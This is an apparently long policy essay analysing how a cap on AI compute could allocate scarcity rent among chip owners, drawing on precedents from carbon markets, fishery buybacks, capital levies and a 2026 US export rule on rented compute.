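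As the cap tightens, the scarcity rent on each remaining chip grows, from $4 an hour at a cap of 4 million chips to $5 at 3 million. The total rent peaks at $16 million an hour when the cap is 4 million, the number of chips a cartel of owners would choose. Owners who keep the rent might therefore welcome some tightening for reasons that have little to do with safety.

All this assumes a limit on the stock or production of chips. If a ceiling on training runs instead pushed the rental price down to, say, $1.20 an hour, owners would not recover what they paid for their chips, and a rent tax would raise nothing.

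### What happened in the European carbon market

The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, is a useful test because governments gave companies nearly all the permits free. Each permit covered one tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments distributed about 2.2 billion a year, roughly 60% of them to the power sector.

Economic theory predicts that companies given free carbon allowances, like those given free compute permits, will charge customers as if they had bought them. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, tested this in Germany and the Netherlands by comparing the price of electricity for delivery a year ahead with the costs of fuel and allowances during 2005. They estimated that between 60% and 100% of the allowance cost was passed on in the electricity price.

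The range is rough. One German estimate was 117%, probably because rising gas prices inflated it, and the Dutch figure for peak hours was 38% for January to July but 78% for the whole year. A preprint of the study gave a wider range of 40% to 100%. Even the low figures mean that customers paid for allowances the companies had received free.

Sijm and colleagues estimated the profits using a model of the electricity markets in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. In the model, free allowances raised profits by €5.3 billion to €7.7 billion at an allowance price of €20. The researchers estimated the windfall in the Netherlands alone at €300 million to €600 million a year.

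Some companies would have profited even if they had paid for every allowance. Nuclear stations need none, but they sell electricity at a price that coal and gas stations have pushed up. Owners of old chips would be in the same position if only new chips needed a permit. Some coal-heavy companies would have lost money without free allowances, so there was a case for giving them some, but governments gave far more than was needed to prevent those losses. The British power sector received free allowances for 134 million tonnes a year, although Sijm and colleagues cite an estimate that 45 million would have been enough for the sector as a whole to break even.

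The study does not show how the windfalls affected investment. Its model holds the stock of power stations fixed, and Sijm and colleagues warn that in the long run the price depends on the cost of building a new station. Ellerman's *New Entrant and Closure Provisions* (2008) addresses investment directly, using theory rather than data. If a profit-maximising company receives a fixed number of free allowances whatever it does, the allowances make it richer but do not change how much it produces, how far it cuts emissions or whether it builds. Under the European rules, allocations did depend on what companies did, because every member state reserved free allowances for new plants and most took allowances away from plants that closed. In the American market for sulphur dioxide, by contrast, new plants had to buy their allowances and closed plants kept theirs.

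The European rules gave out allowances as a reward for having capacity. Denmark promised a new power station 1,710 allowances a year for each megawatt, worth €34,200 at €20 each. In a working-paper version of his article, Ellerman says that this covers almost half the annual capital cost of a gas-fired station. But his inputs, €600 per kilowatt and a 15% annual charge, put that cost at €90,000 per megawatt, so the share is nearer 38%, which is still a large subsidy. *New Entrant Allocation in the Nordic Energy Sectors*, which compares what two hypothetical plants would receive in different countries, also finds that the annual value of the allowances is comparable to the fixed investment cost of a new installation.

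The closure rule kept old plants open because an owner who shut one gave up its future allowances. He had a reason to keep it running even if selling its electricity was no longer profitable. Ellerman shows that if a plant's output had dropped far enough since the government set its allocation, the owner might keep it open even though he would have closed it without a carbon limit. Some countries let owners transfer allowances from a closed plant to a new one, which reduced the problem without removing it.

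The extra capacity was mainly wasteful for electricity, but it could be dangerous for compute. Suppose the cap limits how many chips may run at once, and the government gives a free, tradable permit to anyone who builds a new chip. The chip costs $1.50 an hour in capital, and the permit sells for about $3. A company could then make money by building chips, selling the permits and never switching the chips on. Computing would stay within the cap, but idle chips would accumulate. These would shorten breakout time, because a government that abandoned the agreement could use them. A rule that withdraws permits when an owner scraps old chips would have a similar effect, because owners would keep chips they no longer wanted.

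A government that gives out free permits does the least harm if nothing a company does later can change how many it receives. But such permits are a gift, so they cannot be justified as an incentive to invest.

### Selling permits or taxing chips

A government can avoid this gift by selling permits before companies build or by taxing the chips afterwards. Growiec and colleagues treat the two as equivalent in their effect on inequality, but think the main advantage of permits is that they are harder to evade, particularly if companies may build only inside closely monitored zones. Companies pay for permits before they have any capital or profits to hide, whereas owners who face a tax later can move their capital abroad, understate its value or shift profits to a tax haven.

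That advantage is probably smaller under a cap than in general. Inspectors already have to know where the chips are to enforce the cap, and a flat charge per H100-equivalent requires no estimate of anyone's profits. The charge would give owners a reason to hide chips, but so would a permit that costs $91,000.

The stronger argument for selling permits may be that the government needn't know the replacement cost. Growiec and colleagues mention a well-known difficulty with taxing land, which is separating the land's value from the value of what people have built on it. With chips, the tax authority would have to separate the $3 from the $2, and it could easily misjudge lifetimes or risk. In an auction, the bidders make these estimates themselves. If they see a one-in-five chance that a new chip will earn nothing, they lower their bids from about $91,000 to about $64,000 and still build. A fixed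 tax of $3 would stop them building until the price had risen.

Auctions have weaknesses too. If few companies bid, they may pay much less than the rent. If the government tightens the cap after the sale, permit holders gain from the higher price without having paid for it. In the example, lowering the cap from 5 million to 4 million gives them another $1 an hour, which a modest tax could recover.

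A third possibility is to tax what the chips produce. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Only the company running the model sees exactly how many tokens the model generates, so the company can misreport the number. Irwin and colleagues want the firms that supply the computing power to audit the count. If that fails, these firms would apply a standard rate based on average use and, as a last resort, inspect the system from the inside.

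Irwin and colleagues leave to further research how much of the tax would reach customers. Marshall's example of meteoric stones, which are fixed in supply, suggests an answer for chips under a binding cap. If the tax reduced the value of every use of a chip by the same amount, owners would bear all of it, up to $3 an hour, because the number of chips would not change. But the proposal exempts services sold between businesses, so owners would move chips towards those uses, and consumers would pay part of the tax through higher prices.

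A permit sale still doesn't charge companies for chips they built earlier. In the example, if the owners of 5 million chips with evenly spread ages pay nothing until the chips wear out, they collect about $263 billion in scarcity rent over four years. A government could sell permits for new chips and tax the old ones yearly until they are gone. It would have to pick a cutoff date, and if old chips get better terms, companies that anticipate the date have a strong incentive to build before it.

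## Promised rewards and building ahead of the cap

If a payment to the owners of existing chips comes as a surprise, it doesn't add to the stock of chips. But a company that expects the government to reward owners when a cap takes effect has a reason to buy more chips first. This is an anticipation effect, in which firms change what they build before a rule takes effect because of what they expect it to reward. The reward then causes investment, as the incentive argument predicts, but in chips that supporters of the cap don't want.

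### A chip worth buying only because of a promise

Suppose a company can buy a chip for $30,000. If governments never impose a cap, the chip will earn $34,000 over its life, after running costs and in today's money. If they impose a cap on training that pushes rental prices down, the chip will earn $15,000. The company thinks there is a 40% chance of a cap. On average it can expect 60% of $34,000 plus 40% of $15,000, or $26,400, so it doesn't buy the chip.

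Now suppose the company expects owners to receive a right for each chip they hold when the cap takes effect. The right could be a permit they can sell or a claim to compensation.

| Value of the right | Chip earns without a cap | Chip earns with a cap | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $34,000 | $15,000 | $26,400 |
| $9,000 | $34,000 | $24,000 | $30,000 |
| $15,000 | $34,000 | $30,000 | $32,400 |
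| $20,000 | $34,000 | $35,000 | $34,400 |

The company buys the chip if the right is worth $15,000, since it breaks even at $9,000. The $15,000 right costs the public $6,000 on average, of which $3,600 covers the loss on a chip that wasn't worth buying and $2,400 is profit for the company. If the right is worth more than $19,000, the company earns more with a cap than without one, so any news that makes a cap more likely will lead it to buy more chips.

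The effect also depends on how likely companies think a cap is. Without a promised right, this company would buy the chip if it put the chance of a cap below about 21%. The AI Futures Project puts the odds of Plan A at 20% at most, and an investor who applied those odds to caps in general would buy without the promise. A promised right therefore matters most once a cap has become likely, which is also when governments have the least time to respond to extra building.

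A cap on the stock of chips can create the reward by itself. In the earlier example with five million chips, each new chip earns its owner about $91,000 in scarcity rent. Even a 40% chance of that rent is worth about $36,000. If a government is likely to exempt old chips from permits and taxes, companies can expect this money even if no official mentions compensation.

Fixing the total reward limits the race without stopping it. Suppose companies own a million chips, and the government will divide $15 billion among all the chips that exist when the cap arrives. Each chip's share starts at $15,000, so companies buy more chips, and every purchase reduces the share for the others. They stop when the share falls to $9,000, by which time they own about 1.67 million chips. The government pays no more than planned, but the extra chips lose about $2.4 billion when only their ordinary earnings are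 counted, and inspectors have two-thirds more hardware to monitor. Countries could race in the same way if an agreement gave each of them a share of world compute based on what it held on the day of signing.

Few factories can make advanced AI chips, and they take years to expand. If companies rushed to buy with only a few months' notice, they would mostly bid up chip prices, and chipmakers would collect much of the reward. With several years' notice, chipmakers could expand their factories.

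### Who should bear the risk of a cap

In the first row of the table, the company decides against the chip because a cap might make it unprofitable. One influential view of legal change holds that investors should behave this way. Kaplow (1986) argues in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like any other uncertainty. Governments don't normally compensate a company when customers stop wanting its product, and the prospect of that loss makes companies careful about what they build.

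In *Legal Transitions*, Adler attributes two central points to Kaplow. The first is that relief for people harmed by a new law weakens their incentive to anticipate desirable changes in the law. The second is that insurance markets, where they work properly, deal with the risk, so the government doesn't need to. Kaplow therefore thinks that relief is generally undesirable when the change is desirable, and that governments might even be justified in applying a new rule fully retroactively. For someone who accepts the cap, this means that the risk of an uncompensated loss helps limit compute before any law passes.

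The main defence of grandfathering comes from the legal economist Steven Shavell, who uses the word for any exemption that lets people who complied with an old rule ignore a new one. In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008), he imagines a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, as the law required. A better and cheaper scrubber then appears. A new factory should install it, but the old factory perhaps shouldn't, because it would have to pay for a second scrubber and the public would gain only the improvement over the first.

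In his model, *x* is the cost of a precaution, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident with that precaution in place, and *h* is the harm an accident does. A firm that already has precaution *x₁* should keep it if

*p(x₁)h ≤ x\* + p(x\*)h*

where *x\** is the precaution a new firm should choose. In words, the firm should keep the old device if the expected harm with it is no greater than the cost of the new device plus the expected harm that would remain.

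Monitoring equipment for chips could fit this model well. Suppose an old tamper-proof seal leaves an expected harm of $100 per chip, and a new seal costs $200 and leaves $20. A chip's owner should keep the old seal, because $100 is less than the new seal's total of $220. If misuse turns out to be ten times as harmful, the totals become $1,000 for the old seal and $400 for the new one, so the owner should replace the seal.

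Shavell accepts Kaplow's conclusion where firms pay for whatever harm they cause, and generally for taxes. He rejects it where regulators set a standard, because a factory that is told which scrubber to install has no choice that the prospect of relief could distort. But this reply covers only the type of equipment a firm uses, not how much of the activity it takes up, and no regulator tells a company how many chips to buy today. Shavell concedes that a firm might enter a harmful activity early to obtain grandfathered status, and that grandfathering is desirable less often as a result. This concession matters a great deal under a compute cap, which is about the number of chips. His argument supports letting old chips keep their old seals for a while, but it gives little support to handing out permits in proportion to the chips a company holds.

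Even exemptions for equipment can last too long. The American Clean Air Act exempted power plants built before 1970 from its stricter standards. When Shavell wrote, many of these plants were still running and caused most of the air pollution from power plants. He thinks the exemption should have had a time limit, because old plants cost more to maintain each year while pollution controls improve. Chips wear out faster than power plants, but an exemption could keep old chips running, much as the European closure rule did with power stations.

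The weakest part of Kaplow's argument may be its reliance on insurance. In 2008 Shavell agreed that private insurance made financial relief generally unnecessary. But in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (2014), he finds that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable, mainly because a change in the law causes many losses at the same time. A compute cap would be an extreme case, since an insurer covering every data centre would receive all the claims at once. Shavell concludes that when people dislike risk and cannot insure against it, governments should make new rules somewhat less strict than would otherwise be efficient.

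Softening a cap in this way would allow more dangerous compute, so financial relief seems better. A shareholder in a large technology company can spread the risk by owning shares in other industries, but a heavily indebted data-centre company may have no other resources to cover its losses. This is a reasonable case for partly compensating such companies for chips they have already bought, but offering the same terms on next year's purchases would encourage them to take on more of the risk.

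There is also a political argument for paying owners, because they may block a cap that ruins them. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, acknowledge that free rights can be politically expedient, and cite an argument that they may have been politically necessary in the American market for sulphur dioxide. If a cap can't pass without paying owners, its supporters might sensibly pay them. But supporters should expect owners to ask for more than they need. Shavell remarks that grandfathering lets established firms benefit without appearing to stand in the way of change.

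The political argument also justifies paying companies only for chips they own now, since those are the chips they are fighting to protect. Chipmakers are harder to satisfy, because payments for chips already sold bring them nothing. A promise to reward future purchases would please them, but only because it would lead customers to buy more chips before the cap.

### Fishing boats and fishing rights

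Governments often pay owners to scrap fishing boats when a fishery has too many. Critics complain that new capacity enters the fishery afterwards. According to Costello and Grainger's summary, *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* (Clark, Munro and Sumaila, 2005) extends this criticism to the period before a buyback, when fishers who anticipate the payment may add boats. The expected payment makes a boat a safer investment, much as the promised right makes a chip a safer investment.

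Clark, Munro and Sumaila, in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, call this a time consistency problem. A government may sincerely announce that it will never buy boats, but once there are too many, buying some may be its best option, and boat owners can foresee this. They find that tradable catch quotas, which would replace limits on who may fish, can't be relied on to solve the problem completely.

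The argument is theoretical, and direct evidence that people build boats to sell them to a government would be hard to collect. In Norway, boat owners abandoned a plan to finance a buyback themselves when they learned the government was willing to pay. The prospect of public money changed what they did, but this doesn't show that anyone built a boat to get it.

Costello and Grainger quantify a related case, in which fishers expect future catch rights in proportion to their current catch. They took satellite data on 4,898 large vessels that fished the high seas in 2018 and inferred each vessel's productivity from its estimated catch. In their model, each vessel's operator chooses the most profitable catch and ignores the vessel's effect on the fish stock.

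With no regulation and no expected rights, the stock settles at about 32 million tonnes and the yearly catch at 4.8 million. If fishers are certain that each tonne they catch will later bring them rights worth $500 (a third of the fish's sale price) in a market designed to protect the fish, the stock settles 45% lower, at 17.6 million tonnes. The yearly catch also ends up lower, at 3.4 million tonnes, because there are fewer fish.

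These figures come from a simulation of a market that doesn't exist, and they depend on fishers being sure it will be created. Costello and Grainger also cite an observed case, in which fishing pressure in an area more than doubled after a government announced that the area would become a marine reserve. Nobody had promised those fishers a reward. They were fishing while they still could. Companies could similarly stock up on chips before a limit on production takes effect.

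Chips resemble boats in that owners can buy them in advance and keep them until the payment arrives. Overfishing does its harm before the market opens, and the stock then needs years to recover. But the harm from extra chips comes mostly after the market opens, because they shorten breakout time for as long as they last.

However, promised rights can also encourage investment that people want. *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management* (Anderson, Arnason and Libecap, 2011) argues that fishers create part of the rent from a fishery by discovering and enhancing fish stocks and by turning fish into valuable products. In the paper's analysis, grandfathering raises the expected return on this work, lowers the cost of capital and gives fishers a reason to act together. The paper responds to economists who would rather auction fishing rights and who treat the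 rent as something nature provides.

Like the case against buybacks, this argument depends on people investing because they expect a reward. The two differ on whether that investment is useful. Finding a new stock of fish benefits a fishery, but buying another thousand chips doesn't benefit a capped industry in the same way, because the scarcity rent lasts only while supply stays low.

Some of what Anderson and colleagues describe has a counterpart in computing. Better software can make a permitted chip more valuable, just as better processing can make a fish more valuable. But permits based on chip holdings would reward companies for buying hardware, whether or not they improved any software. Some software improvements would also make training more efficient, which loosens the cap. Permit holders would also have a reason to report companies that hide chips, since hidden compute lowers the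 value of their permits. Those reports would help inspectors, but companies that bought their permits at auction would have the same reason to make them.

The argument about capital markets applies only partly to AI infrastructure. According to Costello and Grainger, auctions discourage investment in Anderson and colleagues' model when capital markets work badly. A small data-centre company might have trouble raising capital, but the largest chip buyers can pay for much of their investment with their own cash.

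### Paying factories to destroy a gas

The clearest evidence that companies will produce something unwanted for a reward comes from the chemical industry. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let factories in developing countries earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23 and sell them to polluters in rich countries.

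Factories earned far more from destroying HFC-23 than the destruction cost them. According to a Macmillan textbook chapter, destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that destruction cost less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. At that peak, a tonne of worthless gas brought in more than €280,000 and cost less than €12,000 to destroy. Michael Wara, a legal scholar, calculated that in some years the factories earned more than twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. The mechanism awarded about a third of all its credits to 19 of these projects.

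Plants appear to have responded to the incentive. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* uses data from registered projects and finds that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Drawing on the plants' own submissions, the campaign group EIA (2010) reported that two plants produced waste gas at a lower rate when it earned no credits, and that several others' yearly refrigerant output matched the amount eligible for credits.

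Without the limit on eligible amounts, the outcome would probably have been worse. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) studied Russian plants in a sister scheme that also covered a second gas, sulphur hexafluoride. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports their finding that three large projects removed the safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels. According to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), waste gas at two or more of the plants increased without a matching increase in the main product, which makes it hard to argue that the plants were merely meeting demand for refrigerants.

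A later study is more favourable to the Clean Development Mechanism. According to Carbon Pulse, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) found that some projects had raised refrigerant production in 2001–2004, the years that set their baselines, and later received too many credits. Other projects received too few, so the errors may have cancelled out in the total. Even if they did, factories still had an incentive to inflate their own baselines, because those that did so gained from it.

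Like the factories, chip owners would control the quantity that earns the reward. But a factory could make more waste gas almost for free, whereas a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and its reward might never arrive. A promised right would therefore mainly affect purchases of chips that were almost worth buying without it.

Obsolete chips are the exception because they are cheap. If every chip earned the same right regardless of its speed, companies could stockpile old ones to collect more rights. They could exploit a payment for surrendering chips in the same way. Basing the reward on H100-equivalents would remove most of this opportunity.

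### Cut-off dates and credit for restraint

A government can avoid the anticipation effect by rewarding only chips that companies bought before a date already in the past. In the example, a chip bought today would then earn no right, so its expected value would fall back to $26,400 and the company would not buy it.

This works only if companies believe the government won't change the date. If the company thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the government will later move the date to include new chips, the $15,000 right again makes the purchase worthwhile. If the right is worth $45,000, a 20% chance is enough. The more generous the reward, the harder it is for a government to convince companies that it won't extend the reward to new chips.

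Costello and Grainger doubt that past base years still work well. Allocating rights by past use has become so common that almost any company can guess it is coming, and often nobody measured use in the earlier years. Governments also tend to ignore the advice to use past base years. The European Union announced its carbon market in 2001 and then let emissions from 2001 to 2004 count towards free allowances.

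Detailed proposals for caps were public by 2025, so a government would have to go back well before then to find chip holdings that were not built up in anticipation of a cap. Holdings at the end of 2022 might serve. But many of those chips are now nearing the end of their useful lives, and a company that owned thousands in 2022 may since have left the business. Paying that company would cause no extra building, but it would do little for the companies that stand to lose most from a cap, and the political argument is for paying those companies. Ownership in 2022 would also be hard to establish. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* has to allow countries time just to locate their large clusters, which suggests that no government has a complete list of who owns chips today, let alone who owned them in 2022.

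*Allocation and Uncertainty*, a paper on how companies respond strategically to environmental grandfathering, proposes that governments use base years from before the announcement until companies begin to anticipate this, and then vary the criteria at random within set limits. If a government were equally likely to base permits on chip holdings or on, say, past spending on safety, the right in the example would be worth $7,500 on average and the company wouldn't buy. But a government would struggle to defend a random rule in public, and companies would lobby over the result. Costello and Grainger cite research on Britain's first carbon allowances, which found that firms with financial ties to members of the House of Commons increased their shares, on average, in an appeal process.

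Declining credit is a compromise between a single cut-off date and none. Chips bought before 2024 might earn the full right, chips bought in 2024 two-thirds of it, chips bought in 2025 one-third, and later ones nothing. This treats a company that bought in good faith in January 2024 less harshly than a single cut-off would. The schedule should name calendar years. If credit depended on a chip's age when the cap began, a chip bought today would earn more credit the later the cap began, and companies would have a reason to buy now and to delay the cap.

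Partial credit still encourages some buying if it covers chips that companies can still buy. If the chance of a cap is 40%, a chip that would earn $39,000 without a cap and $15,000 with one has an expected value of $29,400. A right worth $1,500 under the cap would then make the chip worth its $30,000 price. A large industry will always have some purchases this close to breaking even, so the credit schedule should reach zero before the government announces it.

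Costello and Grainger would go further and reward restraint. Under their "reverse grandfathering", each firm receives a fixed amount minus a deduction for what it used before the market opened. The deduction applies only if the market arrives, so it has to be larger than the deterrent the government wants today. If the chance of a cap is 40%, a company that would lose $7,500 per chip will treat that as a $3,000 loss now. This would deter it from buying a chip with an expected value of up to $33,000.

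But companies may decline the offer, and the largest buyers gain least from accepting it. Suppose each company is promised $75 million, less $7,500 for every chip it buys from now on. A company that plans to buy 2,000 chips has a good reason to buy fewer, but one that plans to buy 200,000 would lose the whole $75 million on the first 10,000, so it will probably ignore the scheme. In the fishing simulation, when the fixed amount is zero and the deduction is large, all 4,898 vessels decline. A bigger fixed amount would persuade more of the large buyers to take part, but the government would have to pay small buyers the same amount and screen out shell companies that never meant to buy chips.

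A government could make the deduction compulsory by announcing that, if a cap arrives, it will charge owners for every chip bought after the announcement. Large buyers could not opt out, and the charge would cost the public nothing. But it would deter some purchases that would have been worth making if the cap never came, and in the example that is still the more likely outcome.

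## Whether lower returns would deter investment that is still wanted

A tax on chip owners may also worry investors who own no chips. If a government takes the scarcity rent from data centres this year, power plant developers, chip factory owners and companies that want to build data centres for permitted compute may wonder whether their profits will be next. This is probably the best reply to the case against rewarding chip owners. On this view, the rewards would add no chips, but withholding them would deprive society of other things it wants.

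Suppose a power plant costs $1 billion and should earn $1.08 billion in today's money. If investors see a 10% chance that a government will one day take half the earnings, they expect $1.026 billion on average and build the plant. If a tax on chips makes them raise their estimate to 20%, they expect only $972 million, less than the plant costs, and don't build it.

Taxing scarcity rent only moves money from owners to the public, but if the tax also deters someone from building a power plant, everyone loses the electricity it would have produced. So this deterrent effect doesn't have to be very large to matter.

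### Why investors may distrust a sincere government

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, show that investors can have good reason to distrust a government that is benevolent and well informed. Patents are one of their examples:

1. The government wants new products, so it promises inventors a temporary monopoly.
2. Inventors spend money because they believe the promise.
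3. Once a product exists, the public would do best if anyone could make it, so a government that chose afresh would cancel the patent.
4. Inventors can foresee this, so they don't spend the money.

Buybacks of fishing boats raise the same problem, which economists usually call time inconsistency. The plan that was best at the start is no longer the best choice later, although nobody's aims have changed. This happens because nothing makes a later government consider how expectations of its decision affected what people did earlier. Kydland and Prescott stress that shortsightedness isn't the cause.

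In their two-period version, people choose *x₁* and then *x₂*, the government chooses policies *π₁* and *π₂*, and *S* measures how well society does. A government that chooses *π₂* afresh in the second period ignores this term:

*(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]*

The term before the bracket is how much the policy people expect tomorrow changes what they build today. The bracket is what that building is worth to society, both directly and through its effect on later choices. If either is zero, choosing the policy afresh tomorrow does no harm.

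Fischer (1980), in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*, applied the problem to taxes on capital. A government would like to promise low taxes on factories, because high taxes discourage people from building them. But once the factories exist, taxing them can't reduce their number, whereas taxing wages still discourages work. Even a government that cares only about its citizens is therefore tempted to tax the factories, and investors who foresee this build fewer.

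Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time inconsistency of benevolent government*, reports that time inconsistency disappears in Fischer's framework if the government uses only taxes that don't distort anyone's choices. A well-set tax on scarcity rent is close to such a tax. It would give a government slightly less reason to tax factories heavily once they are built, though no large country could fund itself from it alone.

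Concern for its reputation may also restrain a government. In a variant of Fischer's model, Chari and Kehoe let both policy and investment depend on what governments did in the past. If investors would stay away for years after a broken promise, a government that needs their money later may keep its word now. The spillover argument depends on investors responding this way, and it assumes that they would regard a tax on chip rents as a broken promise.

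### What a cap changes

A cap changes the value in the bracket. That value is positive for a power plant, so discouraging investment in one does harm. Supporters of the cap think it is zero or negative for frontier compute above the ceiling, so in their view discouraging that investment helps.

Kydland and Prescott give a similar example. Society would rather have no houses on a flood plain, but people build them because they know the government will then pay for dams. The government would do better to convince people beforehand that it won't pay for dams, or to ban the houses.

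A company that builds a huge training cluster because it expects compensation is much like the people on the flood plain, while an investor in a power plant is closer to the inventor. A government with a compute cap therefore has to convince companies building such clusters that it won't compensate them, and investors in power plants that it will leave their returns alone.

Some assets, such as chip factories and power plants, can serve either prohibited or permitted clusters, which complicates the question. If the cap closes a power plant's main customer, the plant loses money whether or not chip rents are taxed, so leaving those rents with chip owners would not help it.

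So the reply applies only to investment in replacement chips, permitted data centres, and the factories and power plants that supply them. Even there, letting chip owners keep the scarcity rent, about $131 billion a year in the example with five million chips, is an expensive way to reassure other investors. A government that wants power plants could instead sign long-term contracts with the people who build them.

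### What happened after capital levies

Governments have sometimes imposed capital levies, which are one-time taxes on wealth. Keen (2013), writing on the International Monetary Fund's blog, warns that a surprise levy can damage the credibility of all tax policy. Companies might fear, for instance, that the government would next stop letting them deduct depreciation on past investments or interest on old loans.

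Keen draws on a 1989 history by Barry Eichengreen, who found only one successful levy, in Japan after the Second World War. It raised over 10% of national income in the year the government collected it. Eichengreen thought it worked partly because an occupying power imposed it, so investors had less reason to distrust later Japanese governments. Elsewhere, long public debates usually gave owners time to move their money abroad.

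O’Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, thinks this record is too gloomy, because Japan was Eichengreen's only case from after 1945. Several European levies of that period went much better than those of the 1920s. He gives estimates from an earlier survey of what they raised:

| Country | Rate | Time to pay | Yield as a share of first-year national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 50% | 30 years | 71.4% |
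| France | 3–20% | 4 years | 4.7% |
| Austria | 1.5% a year | 8–22 years | 3.4% |

The yields are uncertain, partly because inflation reduced the real value of what people paid.

O'Donovan argues that a single levy does little harm if owners can't reduce their bills after hearing about it and believe it won't happen again. West Germany met the first condition with a 1952 law that taxed wealth as it stood in June 1948. Owners can more easily believe a levy won't be repeated when the reason for it is plainly exceptional, such as a world war. According to O'Donovan, surveys of the post-war levies found no significant problem with governments' claims that they were one-offs. Payment by instalments also helped, because owners didn't all have to sell assets at once.

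Still, governments have repeated or extended such taxes. Italy imposed a levy after the First World War and another in 1937 to pay for rearmament, and Finland imposed levies in 1941 and 1945. Iceland and Ireland extended temporary wealth taxes after the global financial crisis, although a backlash followed and both taxes soon expired.

This evidence is mostly about revenue, capital flight and contemporary opinion. None of it measures how much less people invested afterwards, so it gives only modest support to the view that a levy can leave trust intact.

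A yearly tax on scarcity rent would meet O'Donovan's conditions only partly. It would recur, and years of debate about a cap would probably precede it. But the tax could end when the cap does, and unlike a 50% levy on all wealth, it would leave owners the replacement cost of their assets. An investor who expects only a normal return from a power plant would have little to fear from a government that taxed only scarcity rent.

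### Solar plants in Spain and nuclear plants in Germany

In 2007 Spain promised solar plants fixed prices of up to about €0.44 per kilowatt-hour for 25 years. Developers built more than 2,500 megawatts in 2008 alone, though the government had planned for a few hundred. From 2010 the government cut the payments, and in 2013 it replaced the promised prices with what it called a reasonable return, about 7.4% a year before tax. It counted past payments towards that return. Foreign investors brought dozens of arbitration claims, and tribunals have awarded them well over €1 billion.

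Investment did collapse, and Spain added fewer than 100 megawatts of solar power a year from 2014 to 2016. But the government had also stopped offering support to new plants in 2012, when few could make money without it, so these figures don't show how much of the collapse was due to distrust. Panels then became much cheaper, and developers added about 4,000 megawatts in 2019. Any remaining distrust wasn't strong enough to keep investors out once projects were profitable.

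The Spanish return resembles what chip owners would keep after a tax on scarcity rent, but Spain had promised its investors more, in writing and for a stated number of years, to get them to build. No government seems to have promised chip owners the rent from a future cap, and the Spanish case is a good reason for governments not to do so.

Germany extended the lives of its nuclear plants in 2010 and reversed the decision months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. In 2016 its Constitutional Court largely upheld the closures but required compensation for two narrower losses. One was electricity that an earlier agreement had entitled companies to produce and that they no longer could. The other was money they had spent on the plants during the few months when the government was promising longer lives. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, mostly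 for the lost electricity. Vattenfall received about €1.4 billion and RWE €880 million, and Vattenfall dropped an international arbitration claim.

The settlement is weak evidence about spillovers, because German energy investment in those years depended heavily on subsidies for wind and solar power. It is more useful as a model for compensation. The companies recovered losses they could trace to particular government decisions, but not everything the plants might have earned. A chip owner who bought hardware at a government's request, shortly before that government banned its use, would have a similar claim. However, the companies waited a decade for their money, which would not have reassured anyone deciding whether to invest in the meantime.

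### The American rule on rented compute

In November 2026 the United States restricted what data centres around the world may do with American chips. Chinese companies that couldn't import the chips had been renting them in South-east Asia. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around existing controls (BIS, 2026).

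According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of compute. The newsletter ChinaTalk puts that amount at roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

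The rule applies to hardware that companies have already bought, though it is neither a compute cap nor a tax. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that chips already installed abroad can need new authorisation if their owners change how they use them. The rule therefore gives some idea of how investors react when a government takes away an expected use of a chip without compensating the owner.

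Malaysia had the most to lose. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion). All of those approvals came before the rule.

The early reactions were mostly delays. A banking executive in Kuala Lumpur said his institution was putting new deals on hold and expected the industry to need three to six months for more clarity. The data-centre companies DayOne and Firmus Grid paused plans to list their shares, and AirTrunk postponed raising US$1.5 billion through a property trust. The Straits Times doesn't show that the rule caused these three companies' decisions. The industry was also in turmoil because Nvidia's chief executive had resigned that month in a scandal linked to suspected chip smuggling. Oracle decided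 to cancel a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent before the rule, although ChinaTalk links that decision to concerns American officials had expressed.

Forecasts for the next year or so vary a good deal:

- A source who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project told The Straits Times that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen".
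- Lim Siew Khee of the brokerage CGS International expects slower AI-related investment into 2027, particularly in Malaysia and Thailand, as The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports. She thinks other kinds of cloud computing should sustain data-centre investment more broadly.
- Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand in Malaysia to stay strong but shift towards American customers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026).
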